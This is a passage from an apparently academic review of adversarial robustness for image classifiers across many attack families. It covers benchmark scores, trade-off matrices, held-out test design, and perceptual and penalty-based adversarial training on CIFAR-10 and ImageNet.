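*MultiRobustBench* turns the comparison with specialists into a score for CIFAR-10 models, the competitiveness ratio (CR). For each attack a, it divides the model's accuracy by that of a specialist, written acc*:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{100}{|S|}\sum_{a \in S}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(a)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(a)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100\,\min_{a \in S}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(a)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(a)}$$

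The set S contains nine attacks at 20 strengths each, plus the unattacked images. The specialist figure is the mean of three ResNet-18 models, so a larger network can score above 100.

Suppose the specialists reach 80% under a weak attack and 20% under a strong one, and a model reaches 72% and 4%. The model's accuracies are 90% and 20% of the specialists', so its average CR is 55 and its worst-case CR is 20. Kang and colleagues' UAR adds the accuracies before dividing, which would give 76, a score that barely reflects the failure under the strong attack.

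In 2023 the benchmark covered 16 models. The highest average CR was 67.8, for an MNG-AC model that also used extra training data. The highest worst-case CR was 3.3, for a different model, which was trained on perceptual attacks and had only 72.5% clean accuracy. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, this model's accuracy was at most 3.3% under at least one attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

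None of these models was trained on all nine attacks, so the low worst-case scores include failures on held-out families. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest. No model had an average CR above 38.5 on elastic warping alone, or above 50.4 on StAdv, another spatial warping attack.

When *MultiRobustBench* added elastic warping, the hardest attack, to training with perceptual attacks under the max scheme, the CR curves over the course of training hardly changed. Perhaps the perceptual attack usually had the higher loss, so the scheme rarely trained on elastic warping.

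Adding a million synthetic images raised the average scores of models trained on a single family but not their worst-case scores, and an L2-trained model's worst-case score fell. For training that chose randomly among three norms, the extra images raised both scores, so a shortage of images may explain part of the loss in joint training. But the specialists in the scores' denominator were trained without the extra images, so it is unclear whether the gap would also shrink against specialists that had them.

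In late 2025, MultiRobustBench still ranked models on the same nine attacks: three norms, two JPEG attacks, elastic warping, StAdv, colour shifts and perceptual attacks. The site gives separate scores for fog, snow and Gabor noise, but these do not count towards the ranking, so a high CR is not direct evidence of robustness to weather-like attacks. In 2026, Talluri still listed worst-case robustness to several attacks as the most important open gap. He measured a 23.5-point difference between average and worst-case robustness, but his preprint is weaker evidence than the benchmark.

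### The CAS trade-off matrix

Wang and colleagues measured changes instead of specialist gaps. They started from an L-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 model, fine-tuned it on one attack family after another for three epochs each, and measured accuracy under every family before and after each stage. The full matrix covers eleven families. These are the entries for the norms, the weather-like attacks and blur, in percentage points, with each row showing the effect of one training stage:

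| Trained on | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Snow | Blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | +5.8 | +7.7 | +4.1 | +7.4 | +7.0 | +6.3 |
| L2 | −10.5 | +4.1 | +14.2 | +1.4 | +7.9 | −8.5 |
| L1 | +3.7 | +8.5 | +19.2 | +8.9 | +8.4 | +12.3 |
| Snow | −1.1 | −3.3 | +1.0 | +4.0 | −11.7 | +13.3 |
| Gabor | +26.1 | +21.0 | +14.3 | −13.2 | +29.7 | −2.7 |
| JPEG | −15.3 | −13.6 | −8.4 | −1.3 | −24.9 | −7.4 |
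| Blur | +8.9 | +5.9 | −1.8 | −1.2 | +0.5 | +3.7 |
| Fog | −8.8 | −7.5 | −1.1 | +13.5 | −9.8 | +2.6 |

Training on norm-bounded attacks raised accuracy under fog and snow by 4.6 points on average, though L2 training, alone among the norms, lowered fog accuracy. Training on fog or snow lowered accuracy under norm-bounded attacks by 3.5 points on average, and fog training lowered it under all three. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that training on norm-bounded attacks helps against most semantic attacks, while training on most semantic attacks tends to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones.

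The gain in fog accuracy from L-infinity training is consistent with the poor fog accuracy of the norm specialists in *MoRE*. The starting model here had already been trained on L-infinity noise, so any harm to its fog accuracy happened before the first measurement.

Training on JPEG attacks raised accuracy under those attacks by 14.5 points but lowered it under all ten other attack families. Wang and colleagues call this the most severe case of negative transfer, but the accuracy changes from training on wood-grain patterns add up to a larger total loss (−118.9 points, compared with −99.1 for JPEG).

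They also report that the whole matrix sums to −0.355, or −35.5 points, but that figure covers only seven families: the three norms, wood grain, elastic warping, pixelation and snow. It averages −0.7 points over 49 entries. Adding fog, blur, JPEG and Gabor to complete the matrix brings the sum to −157.8 points, or −1.3 per entry. The size of the loss depends heavily on which families are included.

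### How the order of training affects the matrix

The matrix would be easiest to interpret if each stage had started from the same model. Wang and colleagues call the procedure sequential, which suggests that each stage started from the model the previous one produced. If the stages followed the order of the rows, accuracy under L-infinity noise developed like this:

| Stage | Change | Total since the start |
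|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| L2 | −10.5 | −4.7 |
| L1 | +3.7 | −1.0 |
| Wood grain | −21.2 | −22.2 |
| Elastic | −5.2 | −27.4 |
| Pixelation | −6.9 | −34.3 |
| Snow | −1.1 | −35.4 |
| Gabor | +26.1 | −9.3 |
| JPEG | −15.3 | −24.6 |
| Blur | +8.9 | −15.7 |
| Fog | −8.8 | −24.5 |

The Gabor stage supports this interpretation. The starting model came from Croce and Hein, whose L-infinity specialist had 48.1% accuracy under Gabor noise. If Gabor training had started from that level, a gain of 26 points would have raised accuracy to about 74%, which is very unlikely after three epochs on a different attack. The gain is much more likely to be a recovery after wood-grain training and the stages that followed had destroyed most of the model's resistance.

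The order of the stages could explain part of the asymmetry. The norm stages came first, while the model was still in good condition, so each semantic stage started from a model that had already changed a lot. The order could also explain part of the harm from JPEG training, which came straight after the large gains from Gabor training. Accuracy under blur, for example, rose by 29.7 points in the Gabor stage and fell by 24.9 in the JPEG stage.

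Training on fog improved accuracy by only 2.6 points under fog but by 13.5 under snow, and training on pixelation lowered accuracy under pixelation. Wang and colleagues suggest that robustness may still be unstable after only three epochs, and that more epochs per attack might prevent such results. The matrix has no error bars, so we can't tell which of the smaller entries would change sign in a second run.

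The best-supported result for weather is that training on fog helps against snow and vice versa, since the *MoRE* specialists show the same effect in a different experiment. The 8.8-point loss under L-infinity noise after fog training is much less certain. A better test would start every run from the same model, repeat each run with several seeds, and then reverse the order of noise and fog training.

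### Training on natural perturbations

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) had earlier found the opposite asymmetry in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*. They compared L-infinity adversarial training with training on random image changes: elastic deformation, occlusion by a large dot, Gaussian noise, wave distortion, reduced colour saturation and blur. The changes did not include fog or snow, and no attacker optimised them. The researchers fine-tuned a 152-layer network on clean and altered images from five datasets.

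To make the perturbations comparable, each was set to lower an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. Adversarial training made the network less accurate under the natural perturbations, in some cases doubling the drop to about 20 points. It also lowered clean accuracy on four of the five datasets. Training on natural perturbations mostly preserved clean accuracy and helped against the adversarial images, removing the whole drop on two datasets of birds and cars and reducing it to 2 or 3 points on two others.

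The first result fits what Kang and colleagues found with ordinary simulated fog, so norm training does seem to hurt performance in random weather, even if it sometimes helps against adversarial weather.

The second result is weak evidence that natural perturbations can replace adversarial training. The attack lowered an undefended network's accuracy by only 10 points, which is very mild, since ordinary PGD at the usual perturbation sizes leaves such a network with almost no accuracy. Gulshad and colleagues also do not make clear whether they rebuilt the attacks for each retrained network. Adversarial images made for the original network would often fail against a retrained one, even if new images could easily fool it.

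### What norm accuracy costs in semantic accuracy

The trainer can also adjust the balance between families instead of adding or removing them. Wang and colleagues ran CAS on CIFAR-10 with four weights for each norm-bounded family, keeping each of the eighteen semantic families at 1. The last column weights all 21 families equally, calculated from their two group averages:

| Weight per norm | Norms' share of total weight | Clean | Three norms | Eighteen semantic | All 21, equally weighted |
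|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 84.10% | 50.37% | 52.96% | 52.59% |
| 3 | 33% | 84.80% | 52.57% | 52.52% | 52.53% |
| 6 | 50% | 85.26% | 52.91% | 50.67% | 50.99% |
| 12 | 67% | 84.50% | 53.18% | 49.19% | 49.76% |

From the lowest weight to the highest, norm accuracy rises by 2.81 points and semantic accuracy falls by 3.77. Each point of norm accuracy therefore costs 1.34 points of semantic accuracy on average. The rate is far from constant:

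| Change in weight | Norm gain | Semantic loss | Semantic points lost per norm point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.2 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.34 | 1.85 | 5.4 |
| 6 to 12 | 0.27 | 1.48 | 5.5 |

The first increase loses few semantic points for each norm point gained, and the later ones lose about 27 times as many. These figures are based on group averages, and the semantic group has six times as many families as the norm group. Summed over individual families, the full move from 1 to 12 gains about 8 points on the norms and loses about 68 on the semantic families.

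Wang and colleagues conclude that overall robust accuracy stays stable, because their weighted average only varies between 51.8% and 52.6%. But they calculate each average with the weights used in that run, so the falling semantic accuracy counts for less as the norm weight rises. If every average uses equal weights, overall accuracy falls by 2.8 points.

The default weight of 6 corresponds to a score in which the norms and the semantic families count for half each. By that score, the model trained with a weight of 3 does better than the default model, at 52.5% against 51.8%. The weight used to choose attacks during training need not match how much each family matters when the model is used, so a trainer could tune the two separately.

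The later exchange rates are uncertain because the gains of about 0.3 points against norm-bounded attacks are smaller than the standard deviation of 0.54 between CAS runs in the main experiment. The clean accuracies for weights 1, 3 and 12 are also all multiples of 0.1, which is consistent with single runs on 1,000 test images. The semantic losses are larger than this run-to-run variation, so raising the weight above 3 probably lowers semantic accuracy with little or no gain against norm-bounded attacks. The sweep results give only the average over all eighteen families, so the size of the loss on fog and snow is unknown.

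## Attacks left out of training: new families and mixtures of trained ones

CAS trains on every family in its main test, so its averages do not measure how well the model handles an attack it was not trained on. Real attackers have good reason to try new attacks. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Testing on a held-out family imitates this situation, because developers see how the finished model handles that family only when they run the test. An attacker can also combine families used in training, for instance by adding pixel noise to a foggy picture.

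### What a fair held-out test requires

In their 2023 revision, Kang and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as expected accuracy over images and over attack families. With Q for the distribution from which the test draws its families, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{k \sim Q}\left[\min_{x' \in A_k(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x') = y\}\right]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the classifier is right on every altered image in the family and 0 otherwise. UA2 is the case in which Q contains eight equally likely families. The defender may not use any family in Q.

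This ban has to cover tuning as well as training. Tuning includes choosing the attack sizes for training, the strength of a penalty, the epoch at which to stop, and which finished model to publish. If 20 models all have a true snow accuracy of 15%, measured with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them will score about 16.9% on average. A developer who picks that model for its snow score and then reports the score as a held-out result will overstate its accuracy by almost 2 points on average, even though none of the models trained on snow.

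Kang and colleagues also require defenders to let the attack compute gradients through the model, because earlier work had shown that masking gradients does not work as a defence. A held-out test can still overstate robustness if its attacks search too little. In 2019, Kang and colleagues cited a model trained on L-infinity noise that had appeared robust to L2 attacks until other researchers ran PGD for a million steps and found it much less robust. Kang and colleagues used 200 steps in their own tests, and warned that robustness might carry over between families even less than they had measured.

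A score on an attack left out of training also needs a control. If a model trained on fog and noise reaches 20% accuracy under elastic warping, showing whether the fog helped requires a comparison with a model trained on noise alone, using the same architecture, images and training length. The test should also cover several attack sizes, since too narrow a range can reverse the conclusion.

### Why snow is a weak test for a model trained on fog

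A developer who trains on fog and tests on snow could follow every rule above and still learn little about robustness to new attacks. Kang and colleagues calculated how UAR scores on different attacks vary together across adversarially trained models. Scores on fog, snow and Gabor noise were correlated, which they call surprising because the three effects are so different. Scores on the three norms were also highly correlated with each other. Elastic warping and fog had low correlations with the norms and with each other, so the first version of the paper recommended starting with L1 noise, L2-limited JPEG changes, elastic warping and fog, but not snow or Gabor noise.

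Each correlation rests on only seven models, because the calculation excludes any model trained on either attack in the pair. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and several of the seven models were trained on closely related attacks. Because the fog and snow specialists are excluded, the correlation indicates that a model which happens to resist fog tends to resist snow as well, but not that training on fog improves resistance to snow.

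*MoRE* and the CAS trade-off matrix, where training on fog raised accuracy under snow, suggest that a fog-trained model does well on snow mostly because of what the two effects have in common. Elastic warping would be a harder test for a model trained on fog and pixel noise.

The reverse test, training on snow and holding out fog, may be harder. Kang and colleagues also trained snow and Gabor specialists, but only training on fog gave them a high UAR on fog. The snow specialist in *MoRE* did well under fog, but that fog was much simpler than the 2019 fog attack.

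The link between snow and Gabor noise may not be stable either. In the main 2023 table by Kang and colleagues, the correlation between accuracy under the two attacks is about −0.03 across ten ImageNet models. A Swin transformer without adversarial training has 32.0% accuracy under Gabor noise and 4.3% under snow, while a ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity noise has 1.2% and 15.6%. This does not refute the earlier finding, because the 2023 attacks work differently from the 2019 ones and the ten models differ in architecture, training data and the attacks they trained on. But a developer should measure the correlation for the attacks and models at hand before relying on it. The table leaves out fog, so we can't tell from it whether accuracy under fog and snow is still correlated.

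### Baselines from training on one norm

Before crediting multi-family training with a gain on new attacks, one has to know how much training on a single norm achieves. For fog, the 2019 answer was that no norm training gave a high score. For the eight core attacks of 2023, Kang and colleagues give these accuracies for ResNet-50 models on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity training, 8/255 | L2 training, size 5 |
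|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood grain | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Polygons | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixelation | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| **UA2** | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |
| UA2 without JPEG | 1.8 | 10.4 | 10.2 |

The adversarially trained models resist snow about equally well, and far better than the ordinary model, although neither was trained on it. A combined model that reaches 15% under held-out snow is therefore no better than one trained on a single norm. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy by 20 points or more.

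Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline for unforeseen attacks because of its higher UA2. The last row, calculated from the others, shows that this lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Averaged over the other seven attacks, L-infinity training is slightly ahead. Limiting JPEG coefficients is similar to limiting pixel changes, since each coefficient adds one wave pattern to a small block of the image. JPEG is therefore probably the least novel of the eight attacks for a model trained on L2 noise. A held-out average can thus depend heavily on one family that resembles the training attack.

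UA2 rose and clean accuracy fell as the attacks used in training got larger. Training with L2 attacks of size 1, 3 and 5 gave UA2 of 6.4%, 12.2% and 13.9%, with clean accuracies of 69.1%, 62.8% and 56.1%. Training with L-infinity attacks of size 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 gave UA2 of 6.4%, 7.9% and 10.0%, with clean accuracies of 69.1%, 63.9% and 54.5%. A comparison between methods therefore has to match clean accuracy as well as architecture, or gains from a stronger training attack could be mistaken for gains from a better method.

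A high UA2 is also weak evidence of high accuracy under snow. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network without adversarial training, has a UA2 of 19.2%, higher than either adversarially trained ResNet-50, but its accuracy under snow is only 4.0%. A vision transformer trained on L-infinity noise of 4/255 has an accuracy of 27.1% under snow.

Resistance to a trained attack does not always carry over fully to the ordinary version of the same distortion. Kang and colleagues tested their 2019 models on 19 kinds of ordinary image damage that no attacker had optimised. Training on small adversarial attacks generally raised average accuracy, while training on large ones often lowered it, mainly because it reduced accuracy on clean images. As the JPEG attacks used in training grew larger, models resisted adversarial JPEG changes better but classified ordinary compressed images less accurately, though still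 better than an undefended model did. A model trained on adversarial fog would likewise need a separate test on ordinary fog.

### MNG-AC and the choice of baseline

In 2019, adding L-infinity noise to L2 training hardly changed the average score on untrained attack families. The main evidence that training on several norms helps more with new families than training on one comes from MNG-AC, which Madaan and colleagues trained on all three norms with learned noise and a consistency penalty. Kang and colleagues tested it on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, and it had not been trained on any of the eight core attacks. It reached a UA2 of 51.1%, which their main text compares with 21.4% for "the best" norm-trained baseline.

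That baseline is not the best one in the paper. The 21.4% belongs to a model trained on L2 noise of size 2, while a model trained on L-infinity noise scores 39.8% in the same table. The appendix that contains the table puts the gain at 11.3 points, which is the difference from this L-infinity model. Other tables in the paper list further WRN-28-10 models (a wide 28-layer network, the same architecture as the MNG-AC model). The last column divides UA2 by clean accuracy:

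| Training | Clean | UA2 | UA2 / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% | 0.08 |
| L2, size 2 | 95.5% | 21.4% | 0.22 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 86.5% | 39.8% | 0.46 |
| L-infinity, 8/255, another model | 86.1% | 41.5% | 0.48 |
| L2, size 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% | 0.56 |
| MNG-AC, three norms | 88.9% | 51.1% | 0.57 |
| L2, size 0.5, with 50 million generated images | 95.2% | 51.2% | 0.54 |
| L-infinity, 4/255, with 50 million generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% | 0.56 |

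The L2 model behind the 21.4% figure is not a useful baseline, because its clean accuracy looks odd. It is only 0.3 points below that of the ordinary model, whereas training on L2 noise of half the size lowered clean accuracy by 13.5 points. Either the training attack was too weak or the row is for a different model.

The 11.3-point gain over the L-infinity model is a fairer figure, but MNG-AC also trains on L2 noise, which the ImageNet results suggest helps a lot with JPEG. If L2 training raised JPEG accuracy by 33 points on CIFAR-10 as well, it would add about 4 points to UA2. MNG-AC leads the model trained on L2 noise of size 1 by only 5.3 points. It is also 6.6 points more accurate on clean images, and the two models keep nearly the same fraction of their clean accuracy under attack, so most of the 5.3-point lead could come from better classification in general.

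Extra training images may also explain part of the lead. Kang and colleagues took the MNG-AC model from Madaan and colleagues instead of training it themselves, so its training may differ from the baselines' in more than the choice of attacks. In the MultiRobustBench results that Wang and colleagues list, an MNG-AC model with the same architecture has a clean accuracy of 81.5%, more than 7 points below the 88.9% of the model Kang and colleagues used. The benchmark also includes an MNG-AC model trained on extra images. If the 88.9% model was also trained on extra images, the last two rows of the table are the closer comparison, and in those rows training on a single norm does just as well.

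The best estimate from these tables is therefore a gain of about 5 points if MNG-AC used only the standard training images, and no gain if it used many more. Neither estimate isolates the effect of training on several families, because the consistency penalty could help against new attacks even in a model trained on only one norm. Separating the two effects would require training one-norm and three-norm models with the same penalty and the same images.

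An average of 51.1% is also compatible with almost any accuracy on snow, even zero if accuracy on the other seven attacks averaged 58.4%. The search for damaging snow was also shorter on CIFAR-10, with 20 gradient steps instead of the 100 used on ImageNet.

### Adding attack groups to CAS one at a time

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10 that comes closer to testing whether training on weather-like attacks helps with new families. They divided their eighteen semantic attacks into six groups of three:

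| Group | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wood grain, elastic warping, pixelation |
| 2 | Snow, Gabor, JPEG |
| 3 | Glitch, polygons, blur |
| 4 | Edge, fog, texture |
| 5 | Prison, whirlpool, polka dots |
| 6 | Klotski, HSV, perceptual |

(The edge attack adds noise only along the outlines of objects. Prison draws grey bars over the image and changes only the pixels inside them, Klotski slides blocks of the picture around, and HSV changes its colours.)

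The first version of CAS trained on the norms and group 1, the next added group 2, and so on until the model trained on everything. Each norm kept a weight of 6, and each semantic attack in training had a weight of 1. Every version was tested for average accuracy on all the groups, so each group was held out until a version trained on it.

Average robustness over all attacks rose steadily as training covered more groups. From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that training on a broader variety of attacks improves general robustness. But the clear improvements they describe, for groups 3 and 5, came when those groups entered training. The only change they describe in a group still held out is a slight drop in robustness to group 5 when group 4 entered training. Robustness to group 1, which was already in training, also fell slightly at that step.

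The overall average can rise at every step without any gain on held-out attacks. If adding a group raises accuracy on its three attacks by 12 points and changes nothing else, the weighted average over all 21 families rises by 12 × 3/36 = 1 point. Six such steps would raise the average by 6 points, but a new attack would be as effective as before.

Robustness to group 2 (snow, Gabor noise and JPEG) seemed insensitive to training on the other attacks. But group 2 entered training in the second run, so most of the experiment did not test it as a held-out family. When fog was added two runs later, the model was already training on snow, which left less for fog to contribute. The group average could also hide opposite changes among its three attacks.

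Accuracy against norm-bounded attacks fell slightly but steadily. If CAS draws attacks roughly in proportion to their weights, the share of training spent on norm-bounded attacks falls from 18/21 (86%) in the first run to 18/36 (50%) in the last. Those attacks would then have lost over a third of their batches with only a small drop in accuracy, which suggests that the semantic attacks did little damage to norm robustness. The earlier runs may also have included more training on norm-bounded attacks than necessary, which would fit the later experiment with different norm weights.

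The test also does not meet the rule against tuning, because Wang and colleagues recommend values for the reward constant α after comparing averages that include all 21 families. Information about every held-out group could therefore have influenced the method. The groups also entered in only one order. Fog entered at the same time as the edge and texture attacks, so the design cannot show which of the three caused the losses in groups 1 and 5.

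The experiment therefore supports adding an attack to training if one expects to face it. It does not support the claim that more families in training bring better resistance to families outside it. A direct test would train one model without each family k and calculate

$$\text{gain}_k = \text{acc}_k(\text{all families except } k) - \text{acc}_k(\text{norms only})$$

where both models start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps. A positive gain would mean that training on the other semantic families had helped with k. To keep snow from standing in for fog, the trainer should also leave out fog, snow and Gabor noise together. With CAS this is affordable. Twenty-one fine-tuning runs at 2,408 seconds each take about 14 hours, roughly as long as a single run of the average scheme over the same families.

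### Why a mixture lies outside the union

Noise on top of fog changes a picture too much to count as faint noise, and in too fine a pattern to count as fog, so union accuracy does not cover it. The attacker draws fog with settings d and then adds a pixel change δ:

$$x' = A_{\text{fog}}(x, d) + \delta, \qquad \|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{fog}}, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}}$$

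If the fog program can also leave the picture unchanged, a mixed attack can produce every foggy image and every noisy one, so accuracy under a perfect mixed attack cannot exceed union accuracy.

A mixture of two attacks can change a classifier's label even when neither attack can do so alone. If the classifier's score for "dog" on a photograph is 5 points above its score for "cat", and fog can cut that lead by at most 3 and noise by at most 4, the image counts as robust under the union of the two attacks. But if their effects add up, fog and noise together can cut the lead by 7, which changes the label.

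Building this attack takes hardly more compute than building either part. Calculating the gradient for the fog settings already requires the gradient at the pixels, which is also the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, so one forward and one backward pass per step serve both. With ten steps, training on the mixture takes 11 gradients per batch, while the max scheme over fog and noise takes 21. But an attack that always uses both limits in full will almost never produce pure fog or pure noise, so the trainer would have to vary the sizes at random or include the separate attacks as well.

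### Affine attacks: sharing one budget

The mixture above lets the attacker use the full limits of both families, so it can do more damage. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh studied a stricter version called the affine attack. The attacker chooses a number β between 0 and 1 and may use a fraction β of one family's limit and 1 − β of the other's. With β = 0.5 and their CIFAR-10 limits, the attacker can rotate an image by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and add noise of up to 2/255.

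If each attack's effect grew in proportion to its size and the effects simply added up, sharing the budget would never help. Let r₁ and r₂ be the most that the two full attacks can take off the classifier's lead. Then

$$\beta r_1 + (1-\beta) r_2 \;\le\; \max(r_1, r_2)$$

In the dog example, no split of the budget between fog and noise could cut the lead by more than 4. A linear classifier under two norm-bounded attacks behaves the same way, so if it resists the union of the attacks, it also resists their affine mixtures. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, or for attacks whose effect is not proportional to their size.

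Tramèr and Boneh tested models trained under the max scheme. For L-infinity and L1 noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 61.1% on the union to about 58% under affine attacks. For L-infinity noise and rotation, it fell from 65.7% to about 56% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to about 63% on MNIST. The loss was much larger when one of the two attacks moved the image instead of adding to the pixels.

These experiments do not include weather attacks, but the 2019 calibration gives a reason to expect a loss with them too. In that calibration, the best specialist accuracy under fog fell by less than 4 points between size 2048 and size 8192. Against such a model, fog at a quarter of the limit does nearly as much damage as fog at the full limit. An affine attacker could use that quarter and still have three quarters of the noise limit left. Noise of 3/255 added to moderately thick fog might well fool the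 model more often than noise of 4/255 or the thickest fog alone.

### Composite attacks and their order

When changes are applied one after another, their order also matters. If a fog program replaces half of each pixel's brightness with fog, noise of 4/255 added before the fog shrinks to 2/255 in the final picture, while noise added afterwards keeps its full strength. Both orders can occur in practice. An attacker who alters a camera's digital image adds noise after the fog, and one who puts a printed pattern on a road sign adds it before.

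In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2023) built a composite attack that applies several changes to an image in sequence. It can alter hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate the image and add L-infinity noise. It tunes each change with its own PGD steps and searches for the most damaging order. Their generalised adversarial training uses these composite images instead of images from one attack family. They report that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the resulting models resist both the single attacks and their combinations better than models trained only on L-infinity noise.

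That comparison shows the value of training on the colour changes and rotations in the test, but it does not isolate the value of combining them. The right control for that is a model trained on the same components separately, under the max or average scheme. The components do not include fog or snow. Contrast and brightness changes imitate one effect of uniform fog, but they affect the whole picture uniformly, whereas adversarial fog can vary across it.

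The CAS models train on one family at a time, and Wang and colleagues list composite attacks as a direction for future work. Including mixtures would quickly lengthen the list of attacks, since 21 families form 420 ordered pairs and 7,980 ordered triples, even before sizes are chosen. An epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 batches of 128 images, so ten epochs provide about 3,900 batches, or roughly nine for each pair or one for every two triples.

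## Defences that do not depend on a fixed list of attacks

Twenty-one attack families form thousands of mixtures, and an attacker may use a family that isn't on the trainer's list. Instead of adding attacks one by one, a trainer can use one broader set of attacks, change the training so that resistance carries over to other families, or update the model when a new attack appears.

### Perceptual adversarial training

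Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the list with one very large family, which contains every change that leaves an image looking nearly the same to people. No formula for human perception exists, so they approximate it with LPIPS, a distance calculated by a neural network. The network processes both images, and LPIPS compares the outputs of its inner layers. If φ(x) is the list of those outputs for image x, after scaling each layer to a comparable size, then

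$$d(x, x') = \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training in which the allowed set contains every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The distance can come from a separate network, such as the older image classifier AlexNet, or from the classifier in training. Projecting onto this set is slow, so the training attack uses a penalty instead. It maximises

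$$L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x') - \varepsilon\big)$$

and raises λ from 1 to 10 over the course of the attack. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows outside it. Some training images end up slightly over the limit, which does little harm in training but makes this fast version unsuitable for testing.

To check the distance against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of original and attacked images and asked whether the two differed. They used seven attacks at three sizes each, and did not include fog or snow. The share of "different" answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the AlexNet distance.

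Unlike a union, the perceptual set also contains mixtures, such as a slight colour shift with faint noise, as long as the total distance stays under the limit. But most adversarial fog probably lies outside the set, because fog that people can easily see changes how the image looks.

### How PAT compares with union training

Laidlaw and colleagues compared PAT with three union schemes on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50. The union schemes trained on all four attack families in the test, and PAT trained on none of them:

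| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial warping | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| Average scheme | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| Max scheme | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT, distance from the classifier | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

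When PAT uses the classifier itself to measure distance, it matches the max scheme's accuracy on the union of attacks in a quarter of the training time. When it uses AlexNet instead, its accuracy on the union is 6.4 points higher than the max scheme's, but its clean accuracy is 12.4 points lower. Training the max scheme on larger attacks might have produced a similar trade-off, so the AlexNet result is weaker evidence for PAT than the first result.

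On ImageNet-100, PAT reached 32.5% union accuracy over five families, compared with 0.9% for random choice and 12.3% for L2 training. Random choice is a weak baseline here. It had scored about as well as the average scheme on three norms, but it scored 14 points lower than that scheme in this CIFAR-10 test, so something in these runs lowered its score. Laidlaw and colleagues thought the max and average schemes would take too much compute on ImageNet-100.

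The four attack families are also less new to PAT than they seem. Nearly every image on which an L2 or spatial attack succeeded was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, so PAT's training largely covered the attacks used to test it.

Kang and colleagues tested PAT on attacks less similar to those it was trained on. On 100 ImageNet classes, a PAT model averaged 26.2% accuracy over eight attacks, including snow but not fog (the UA2 metric), compared with 22.6% for the best norm-trained model. The 3.6-point gain is evidence that PAT transfers to new attack families, but it is much smaller than the union figures suggest.

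The network that computes the distance can also be fooled. *R-LPIPS* (2023) introduces a version of LPIPS that is harder to fool and uses it to limit the attack. On CIFAR-10, PAT models showed some resistance to attacks limited by the original distance but were highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the new one. Part of this drop in resistance may come from larger visible changes to the images, since the same numerical limit may allow different amounts of change under the two distances.

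### A price on noise instead of a limit

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, argue that PAT works mainly because of its penalty, and that the perceptual distance matters less. Their attack keeps a penalty but applies it to the plain L2 norm of the pixel change:

$$\max_\delta\; \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) - \lambda\|\delta\|_2 \Big]$$

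Here the loss L is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the true one. The noise has a penalty of λ per unit instead of a hard limit, so the attacker adds noise as long as each unit raises L by more than λ. With λ = 0.5, the attacker adds noise that raises L by 0.8 per unit, but not noise that raises it by 0.3.

The attack takes five steps:

1. Start from a small random change.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss minus the penalty.
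3. Divide the gradient by its largest entry, so that every step has a comparable scale.
4. Move the change along the gradient.
5. Raise λ, shorten the step and repeat from the second operation until five updates are complete.

Early updates can therefore move far from the original image, and later ones move back towards it. Images that the network classifies confidently and correctly get large changes, while confidently misclassified ones get almost none. A PGD attack with a fixed limit changes both kinds of image by about the same amount. Five updates take about half as long as the usual ten-step PGD attack.

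In theory, the slope of the maximum loss with respect to the attack's L2 size is λ at the best δ, so an attack whose changes are larger by Δε can raise the loss by only about λΔε. On CIFAR-10, the measured slope averaged 0.38 for the new method, 0.76 for PAT and 0.86 for L2 training. An attack larger by 0.5 could therefore add about 0.19 to the loss with the new method, compared with 0.43 with L2 training.

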